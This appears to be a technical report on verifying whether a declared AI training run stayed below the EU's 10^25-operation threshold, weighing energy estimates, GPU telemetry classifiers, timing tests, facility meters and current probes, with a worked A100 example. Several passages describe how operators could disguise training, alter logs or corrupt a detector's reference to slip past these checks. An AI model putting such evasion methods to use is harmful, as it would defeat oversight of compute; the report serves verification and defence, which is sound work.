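The bound assumes an energy meter that the operator can't influence. A verifier working from performance counters has only an estimate of the energy, which weakens the bound even if every log is genuine.

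Model error adds to the unexplained energy. If the estimate could be 10% too low on a chip drawing 400 watts, the verifier can't account for another 40 watts, about as much as the whole overhead band. Including those 40 watts in the formula raises β from 0.34 to about 0.58 for a verifier who has re-run the work, and from 0.059 to about 0.11 at the bottom of the table.

For the 5 GWh example, a 15% error either way means the chips actually used between 4.25 and 5.75 GWh, which widens the range of operations to between 7.0 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25.

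Better models can reduce this error. Liu and colleagues predicted energy on a B200 with an average error of 0.69% from counts of hardware events. But they collected the counts with a profiler, and their model needs new coefficients for each card, even for cards of the same product. It must also be calibrated on input values like those in the job. A verifier with routine logs from 8,000 chips has no profiler counts, per-card coefficients or calibration on similar inputs.

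More calibration can't fully correct for the effect of operand values on energy use, because the counters don't register those values. Models such as *EnergAIzer* set α to the fraction of time each unit is busy, so two runs with the same counts get the same estimate even if one used almost twice as much energy for its arithmetic.

A trusted meter and an estimate from counters differ most when the operator leaves work out of the logs. With the meter, every hidden operation adds at least 0.51 picojoules to the total, whatever the operator reports. The estimate omits the energy used by any work that the counters don't show, so it can't limit hidden work. Re-running the declared work can't restore the limit, because the verifier has no independent total to compare with the result.

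The only remaining limit on hidden work is the chips' capacity. In the example run, the declared work uses 40% of the chips' 16-bit capacity. The other 60% would allow up to 2.7 × 10^25 operations in an 8-bit format, nearly three times the EU threshold. The verifier could have calculated this limit from the chip-hours and the declared total, without using counters.

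## Corroborating the estimate with evidence from outside the operator's systems

A counter-based energy estimate covers only the work in the operator's logs, so a verifier who suspects hidden work needs evidence from outside the operator's systems. Some sources show how much computation ran and others show what kind it was, for example training or inference (running a finished model to answer requests), but few show both.

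Access is the main practical constraint. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by whether they need little or no access, the suspected country's permission, or special rules for hardware.

| Evidence | Access the verifier needs | What it can show | Use on a finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | None | Whether an undeclared site exists | Yes, if images from the time exist |
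| Utility bills and facility logs | Records from the power company or data centre | How much energy the site used | Yes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | People who worked on the run | How much and what kind, if they know and tell | Yes |
| Workload classifier | Telemetry the developer can't alter | What kind | Yes, if someone logged it |
| Timing and memory tests | Permission to run programs on the chips | Whether a chip is busy | No |
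| Fast meter on the building's supply | Entry to the site | How much energy, and whether training ran | Only if already installed |
| Current probe on a GPU | Entry to the servers | What kind | Only if already installed |

### Records and people

After a training run has finished, the verifier mostly has to rely on records and people. A utility bill gives an energy total, which people can help explain by saying what the energy was for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors that companies listed for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. An engineer who doesn't know that the declared total is false may still remember how many chips the run used and for how long, and the verifier can compare that answer with the declaration.

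A developer could limit this risk by telling only a few loyal employees. Baker and colleagues also warn that interviews will become less useful as AI takes over engineering work, because fewer people will know what happened. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Images can help find a data centre missing from the inventory, but they can't show which jobs ran at a known one.

### Classifying work from telemetry

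A workload classifier learns from labelled examples to tell training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built one from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report, including utilisation, memory use, clock speeds, temperature and power. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in total. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, and it mislabelled 3.1% of other work as training.

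About 30% of the runs were disguised training. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, even with disguises it had not been trained on. It caught 43–87% of runs with the hardest disguises, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The multi-GPU result is more relevant to large training runs, although no test used more than eight GPUs.

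Power is one of the nine readings, so a verifier would have to retrain the classifier for chips that don't report it. All nine come from software on the monitored machine. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that an operator who owns the hardware could forge them unless the chip protects and signs its telemetry. The classifier is more useful when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud company can collect the readings itself.

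### Timing and memory tests

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, avoid the chip's own readings altogether. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which arrives later if the GPU is busy with something else. They tried three kinds of puzzle:

- a search that needs a lot of memory and many parallel attempts
- a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before
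- large matrix multiplications, which occupy the tensor cores

They ran the first two on an Nvidia T4 and the third on an H100. Language models running at the same time slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more.

A fourth test checks whether the GPU's memory is free. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then at unpredictable times requests a calculation that needs that data. If the data has moved to the host computer's memory, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. A 72-billion-parameter model left too little room for the data and caused a visible delay.

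The memory test suits chips that the operator says are idle, because a chip doing declared work needs its memory. The three puzzles leave more memory free, but they use power and slow other jobs if they run continuously. Monfared and colleagues give no rates for false alarms or missed detections. The tests can identify which model of GPU answered, but not which individual chip. A late answer justifies asking the operator for an explanation, but it is weak evidence of a violation.

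### A fast meter on the building's supply

A trusted meter on the building's supply gives an energy total, and if it samples fast enough, its readings can also be used to detect training. In each training step, which takes about a second, the chips draw more power while they compute than while they exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre running one large job and several smaller ones, and tested a detector that tracks the rate of the steps as it changes.

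In five-minute traces, the detector found at least 96% of training runs that the operator wasn't trying to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to about a third, so an ordinary hourly energy log would not help.

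A 1% false-alarm rate on five-minute traces means about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over 24 hours, which gave a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for the whole day. The detector then caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they found. Watching for longer would have caught almost none of the rest. But in a test on a small language model, that disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result, and the extra work would also show up in the energy total.

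These results all come from simulated power traces. The researchers wrote the inference part of the simulation themselves and haven't compared it with measurements from a real data centre. Large batches of inference can have a similar rhythm and cause false alarms. Some sites may also install equipment to smooth their power draw for the benefit of the grid, and the verifier would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

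The detector can't measure how large a training run was. In the 8,000-chip example, the developer has already declared 33 days of training, so detecting training on those days adds no new information. The detector would be more useful in the weeks before and after, or at another site that supposedly runs only inference.

### A current probe on one GPU

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 1,610 five-second traces at about 10 million samples a second. Of these, 930 came from ordinary work (17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads) and 680 from disguised training. On ordinary work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy for models that weren't in its training data.

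Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training in four ways, which cut its speed by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth, depending on the model. An extra detection rule raised the fourth result to at least 98%, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so it may not work as well on others.

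A classifier like this needs examples of training, but the detector in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, needs only examples of the declared work, which was inference and idling. It flags anything that looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model and other programs. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

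One false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 900 an hour across 8,000 GPUs. A verifier would need to use a stricter alarm rule or put probes on a random sample of GPUs. An alarm also means only that the work doesn't match the declaration. Undeclared non-AI programs, such as plain matrix multiplications, set off the detector almost continuously.

The detector is only as good as its reference, the recording of declared work that it learns from. Mistakes in the reference can have very different effects:

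- When Kimpson left idling out of the reference entirely, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. The verifier would notice this immediately.
- When the reference contained some training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The verifier would see nothing wrong.

Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording of the reference and spread it over several sessions. A detector using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. The verifier should also run known training from time to time to check that the detector catches it. That training has to resemble what an operator might hide, because a detector with a corrupted reference can still catch ordinary training.

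Neither study's probe can measure total energy, because it responds to changes in current but not to its steady level, and it misses the power that reaches the card through its slot. The probe also has to clamp around a cable, but the H100s in the example draw their power from the server's baseboard. Baker and colleagues note that precise measurements of individual chips may require changes to the server's design.

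### Combining the evidence with a counter-based estimate

An external energy total tests the estimate as a whole. If the two differ by more than model error and site overheads can explain, the logs are incomplete or wrong, or the power model is less accurate than the verifier thought. A trusted total also lets the verifier calculate β, the limit on hidden work, which can't be calculated from a counter-based estimate.

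A workload label helps the verifier decide which part of the estimated energy to convert into training operations. Suppose the logs for the 8,000 chips cover 60 days, with an estimated 3,500 megawatt-hours used during the declared run and 2,000 during 27 days that the operator describes as inference. If a classifier also labels those 27 days as inference, the verifier can leave out the 2,000 megawatt-hours. If it attributes a quarter of that energy to training, another 500 megawatt-hours may count. At the same energy per operation, that would raise the total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU threshold.

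False positives would matter less here than missed training. If Rahman and Tajdari's 3.1% false-positive rate applied evenly to the 2,000 megawatt-hours, the classifier would mislabel about 60 megawatt-hours as training, less than 2% of the declared run's energy. Missing half of a large disguised run would be a much bigger error.

A correct label still doesn't settle what counts toward the EU total, so the verifier also needs the job records.

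The label should also come from a different source than the estimate. If an operator submitted genuine logs from a smaller training run, they would pass both the classifier and the power model, but an external energy total could expose the substitution.

Baker and colleagues describe another check, which compares declared work with the hours the chips were active. Meters on the servers can show those hours even if they are too imprecise to give a useful operation count. The verifier then works out how many hours the declared work should have taken:

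expected chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best realistic MFU)

Performing 9 × 10^24 operations on H100s at 50% MFU takes 5.1 million chip-hours, but the example run used 6.3 million. The other 1.3 million would be enough for 2.3 × 10^24 more operations at the same efficiency. In the example, the gap arose because the developer reached only 40% MFU, but a verifier using this check can't distinguish lower efficiency from hidden work. Genuine counter readings could distinguish them by showing how busy the arithmetic units were, so counters are worth collecting even when the verifier has meters.

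### How layers of evidence cover each other

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for international agreements:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. devices that record data passing between chips
3. analogue sensors, such as power meters
4. whistleblower programmes
5. staff interviews
6. national intelligence

Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance on its own, so that a failure in one doesn't defeat the whole system. A layer may need several methods to do this. For instance, power meters can't confirm that the declared work took place, so the sensor layer also includes re-running random parts of that work on trusted chips.

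The layers also make each other harder to defeat. An operator needs people to tamper with a meter, and any of them might report it or reveal it in an interview. Inspectors can look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, which would make a meter's total too low.

Corroboration works only if the sources of evidence don't share a weakness. A facility meter and an engineer's account of the run are largely independent, but a counter-based estimate and a classifier that reads the same logs both depend on those logs being accurate.

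Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The 2026 probe and meter studies are a start, but they cover only single GPUs and simulated data centres. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so they could begin sooner.

### What power data can reveal about a model

Operators have good reason to resist detailed power monitoring. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture and hyperparameters (the settings its developers chose) from a GPU's magnetic emissions. Other researchers did the same with power and energy readings available to another program on the same machine. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered model weights through physical measurements.

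Rahman and Tajdari describe their telemetry as privacy-preserving because it contains no weights, training data or hyperparameters. But the earlier experiments show that an observer may be able to infer some of those details from the readings. One reading a second should reveal much less than millions a second, but Rahman and Tajdari didn't test how much.

The simplest protection is to collect no more detail than the check requires. To test a counter-based estimate, the verifier needs only the meter's total at the start and end of the run. Detecting training at the facility level requires two readings a second, which would still reveal roughly how long each training step lasts. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still about 95% accurate after they cut the sampling rate 256-fold.

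Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters on site with the operator present, as nuclear inspectors do. The operator could take apart a random sample of the meters to look for hidden functions. For detailed traces, Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help secure and that releases only an agreed amount of information. They list building these clusters among the tasks that remain. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, with simple verification devices in data centres and a jointly verified facility for privacy-preserving analysis.

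## A worked check of one declared training run

The following case is invented, although most of the error figures come from real tests. An operator declares that it trained a model on 10,000 A100s for 75 days in bf16, a 16-bit number format, at 40% utilisation. With a peak of 312 trillion operations per second per chip, that gives

10,000 × 6.48 × 10^6 s × 312 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 8.1 × 10^24 operations

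The total is 19% below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. At full utilisation the same chips would have performed 2.02 × 10^25 operations, so the run would have reached the threshold at 10^25 / (2.02 × 10^25), or about 49.5% utilisation. To check that the run stayed below the threshold, the verifier has to distinguish 40% utilisation from 49.5%.

The European Commission's 30% accuracy margin doesn't settle the matter, because 30% above the declared figure is 1.05 × 10^25.

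The operator provides logs of multiprocessor activity, memory activity, clocks and temperatures for 99% of the chip-hours. The logs contain no power readings and no tensor activity, so the verifier can't count operations directly. A power model fitted on a reference A100 uses the logs to estimate an average of 350 watts per chip, below the chips' 400-watt limit.

### From watts to utilisation

At 350 watts each, 10,000 chips use about 6.3 GWh in 75 days. Dividing that energy by the declared number of operations gives 2.8 picojoules per operation, which is more than the 1.10–2.19 picojoules that Kimpson and colleagues measured for 16-bit matrix multiplication on an A100.

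The difference doesn't mean that the operator hid anything. In those tests the A100 reached up to 247 trillion operations per second, about twice the rate in the declared run. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts. If about 80 watts of the chip's power doesn't depend on the work, it adds 0.32 picojoules per operation at the faster rate and 0.64 at the slower one. That increase of 0.32 explains about half of the excess over 2.19. The other half comes to 37 watts per chip, which could plausibly go to memory traffic, communication between chips and work other than matrix multiplication.

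A verifier who divided 6.3 GWh by the energy-per-operation range for matrix multiplication would get between 1.04 × 10^25 and 2.06 × 10^25 operations. Both figures are above the threshold, so the verifier would falsely accuse an honest operator.

A safer check compares the estimated power with what a reference A100 draws during training at known utilisation. Suppose the reference chip draws 350 watts at 40% utilisation. Enskat and Wiesner fitted a slope of 4.49 watts per percentage point for the A100, so the 9.5 points between the declared utilisation and the threshold correspond to about 43 watts. A run that just crossed the threshold would therefore draw about 393 watts.

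The assumed 350 watts is plausible. In Enskat and Wiesner's largest batches, the A100 averaged 307 watts at 28.1% utilisation, and extending their slope to 40% gives about 360 watts.

Their general A100 model, which covers every number format and batch size they tested, had an average error of 11%. If the verifier's model is about as accurate, its typical error is 39 watts, almost as large as the gap. The estimate matches the declaration exactly, but the same estimate would be unsurprising if the chips had really run at 49%.

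Their separate lines for each number format and batch size had an average error of about 1%, or 4 watts. A matched model like this could separate the two cases if the logs are genuine. However, each line was fitted to only six averages, and the scatter around the A100 lines was 2.1%. Every batch consisted of copies of a single prompt, and the jobs ran on one GPU, so the results include no communication between chips. The verifier should allow an error of at least 3% for its own matched model, which is fitted on an eight-GPU server.

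### The error budget

The error budget below compares a general model fitted on one reference card with a matched model fitted on eight. Each entry is a typical error in average power per chip. An error of one watt corresponds to about 4.5 × 10^22 operations over the whole run.

| Source of error | General model, one card | Matched model, eight cards |
|---|---|---|
| Power model | 39 W (11%) | 11 W (3%) |
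| Reference sensor | 18 W (5%) | 6 W (1.8%) |
| Operating point | 27 W (voltage known to within 5%) | 5 W (to within 1%) |
| Chip variation | 11 W (3%) | 4 W (1.1%) |
| Combined | 51 W | 14 W |
| Missing devices | Up to 9 W more | Up to 9 W more |
| Non-training work | 4 W less, if confirmed | 4 W less, if confirmed |

The combined figures are the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual errors, because errors with unrelated causes are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they were, they would add up to 94 and 26 watts.

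The sensor line uses the roughly 5% error that Yang and colleagues found in built-in sensors, in tests that included ten A100s. Averaging over eight cards reduces this error to 1.8% if the cards' errors are independent.

An external meter can do better, but only if the GPUs' power can be separated from the rest of the server's. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s. The meter was very accurate, but it recorded the whole server's power, so they had to subtract the power used by everything except the GPUs. The power that no internal sensor covered was 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts in a stress test of the processors and memory. Spread over four GPUs, the difference is about 40 watts each, nearly the whole gap in this case. The verifier should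 either meter the GPUs' own supply or measure the rest of the server's power with the processors as busy as they are in training.

Kocher and colleagues also compared the built-in sensor with the meter while training 500 image-recognition models. The correlation was 0.99 over complete training runs but only 0.64 over single passes through the data. In 39% of those passes, Nvidia's command-line tool returned ten readings or fewer in about 12 seconds, when it should have returned more than 100. Reading the sensor through the underlying library raised the correlation to 0.99 in a follow-up test. A verifier calibrating with short programs should therefore count the readings before using them. Even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't rule out bias, since a sensor that always reads 5% low can correlate perfectly with the true power.

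For the operating point, the budget assumes that about 270 of the 350 watts is switching power, and that a 5% voltage error changes this power by about 10%. The smaller figure assumes that the verifier ran the reference server at the logged clocks and under the same power limit.

The chip-variation line is based on Kimpson and colleagues' finding that A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%. An unusual reference card could introduce a much larger error. Sinha and colleagues found outliers that ran up to 1.5 times slower than the median GPU in their clusters.

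The last two lines concern coverage. Logs are missing for 1% of the chip-hours. The chips could have performed at most 4 × 10^23 operations in that time, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at peak speed, so the total could be higher by up to that amount. Excluding non-training work would lower the total. Suppose the job records assign 2% of the logged work to evaluations, which don't count toward the EU total. The verifier can subtract that work after confirming what it was, but shouldn't rely on the subtraction to clear the operator.

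Activation recomputation, which also isn't counted, could have a much larger effect. Full recomputation would raise the chips' actual utilisation from 40% to 53% and add 60 watts at the same slope, which is more than the whole gap. The budget assumes that the launch settings show no recomputation.

### Which errors average out

Random errors hardly matter in a run this long. Average power varied by about 1% when Enskat and Wiesner repeated the same A100 jobs, and that variation becomes negligible when averaged over thousands of chips and 108,000 minutes. If the operator's chips differ in power by 3%, the average over 10,000 of them varies by only 0.03%, or about 0.1 watts.

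The errors in the first four lines of the budget are mostly systematic. Better calibration can reduce them, but more logs from the same run can't.

### A three-way decision rule

The verifier can turn the budget into a range by allowing two combined errors either side of the estimate, plus the missing devices at the upper end. The verdict then depends on where the range lies:

- Consistent: the whole range is below 10^25, so the evidence supports the claim that the run stayed below the threshold.
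- Inconsistent: the whole range is above 10^25.
- Undecided: the range includes 10^25.

The general model gives a range of 3.5 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25, which leaves the verdict undecided. The matched model narrows the range to 6.8 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^24, which changes the verdict to consistent, though only narrowly. If logs were missing for 2% of the chip-hours instead of 1%, the verdict would again be undecided.

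The rule can't produce an "inconsistent" verdict in this case. Even with the matched model, the estimate would have to exceed about 420 watts, and the chips can't draw more than 400. A run that crossed the threshold would also be so close to the power limit that power might rise less steeply with utilisation, shrinking the 43-watt gap. If the logs show that the chips spent much of the run at their power limit, the verifier should treat the case as undecided. Proving a violation would take other evidence, such as tensor-activity logs or records of how many tokens the operator processed.

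The check uses two combined errors because a miss would let a model above the threshold avoid its legal duties. If the errors follow a bell curve, a run exactly at the threshold would pass the matched test at most about one time in 40. This caution also means that an honest operator running at 40% would get an undecided verdict about one time in three.

Under the limits that Stan reported, a false alarm could also expose a company with a turnover of €10 billion to a fine of €300 million. An energy estimate with these margins is too weak to justify a fine or a restriction on sales.

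An undecided verdict should lead to a request for more evidence. The Commission promises a staged and proportionate approach in its guidelines. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In this case, the most useful evidence would be the batch size and launch settings, which the verifier needs for a matched model, and a few profiled training steps.

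### Claims at other distances from the threshold

Whether the error budget is adequate depends on the claim being checked. The table assumes the same 10,000 chips and 75 days, genuine logs, and an estimate that agrees with the declaration.

| Declared operations | Utilisation | Gap to the threshold | General model | Matched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 47% | 11 W | Undecided | Undecided |
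| 8.1 × 10^24 | 40% | 43 W | Undecided | Consistent |
| 4 × 10^24 | 20% | 133 W | Consistent | Consistent |
| 10^24 | 5% | 200 W | Consistent | Consistent |

The general model is enough to check the claim that is ten times below the threshold. Its main weakness at such low utilisation is that chips waiting for memory draw more power than the straight line predicts, by 70–120 watts on the data-centre cards that Enskat and Wiesner tested. The extra power makes utilisation look too high, so it could change a verdict from consistent to undecided, but it wouldn't help to hide a large run.

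An operator claiming so small a run would more likely have used fewer chips. At 40% utilisation, 10^24 operations take about 1,240 A100s running for 75 days. In that time, those chips could perform at most 2.5 × 10^24 operations in bf16, or 5 × 10^24 in 8-bit integers. The verifier can return a verdict of "consistent" from the chip inventory alone, without a power model.

### If the operator may have altered the records

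The error budget covers only unintentional errors, so it doesn't apply if the operator may have edited the logs. Lowering the activity readings by about a fifth would make a run at 50% utilisation look like one at 40%, and a matched model would only narrow the range around the wrong figure.

The original claim therefore remains undecided, however good the calibration is. The declared work leaves 60% of the chips' time free, enough for another 1.2 × 10^25 operations in bf16 or twice as many in 8-bit integers. The operator would need 1.9 × 10^24 more operations to reach the threshold, or 9.5% of the chips' bf16 capacity.

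Even a trusted power meter might not be enough. Only two of Kimpson and colleagues' limits on hidden work, 0.071 and 0.059, are below 0.095, and they are the two that also restrict the type of hidden work.

They also tested the problem on a real chip. In one pair of ten-second runs, the total energy differed by only 0.9%, although one run contained hidden work that used 19% of the chip's capacity, twice what this operator would need. However, the declared work in that test used only 10% of capacity, and their programs wouldn't have had time to hide anything if it had used 40%.

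The smaller claim is much less vulnerable to altered counters, because they don't change the capacity of 1,240 chips. The verdict remains consistent if the verifier can confirm the inventory independently. To reach the threshold, the operator would have to hide at least 1,230 more A100s running 8-bit integer operations at peak speed for the full 75 days, or about 11,000 more running in bf16 at 40% utilisation.

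### Wording for the verifier's report

The report should call the 350 watts an estimate and state what the conclusion depends on. For a cooperative operator and a matched model, a verifier could defend this wording:

Average power, estimated from the operator's logs, is about 350 watts per accelerator. Based on calibration with similar hardware and training jobs, the run used an estimated 6.8 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is consistent with the declared total and below the threshold of 10^25. This conclusion assumes that the logs are genuine and that the operator listed every accelerator it used. It doesn't cover computation at other sites.

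With only the general model, the range would be 3.5 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25, and the verifier would have to write that the estimate doesn't establish whether the run crossed the threshold. If the operator could have altered the records, the wording should be:

The operator's logs are consistent with its declaration, but the operator controlled those logs and no independent energy measurement exists. The declared accelerators also had enough spare capacity to cross the threshold, so the available evidence doesn't establish that the run stayed below it.
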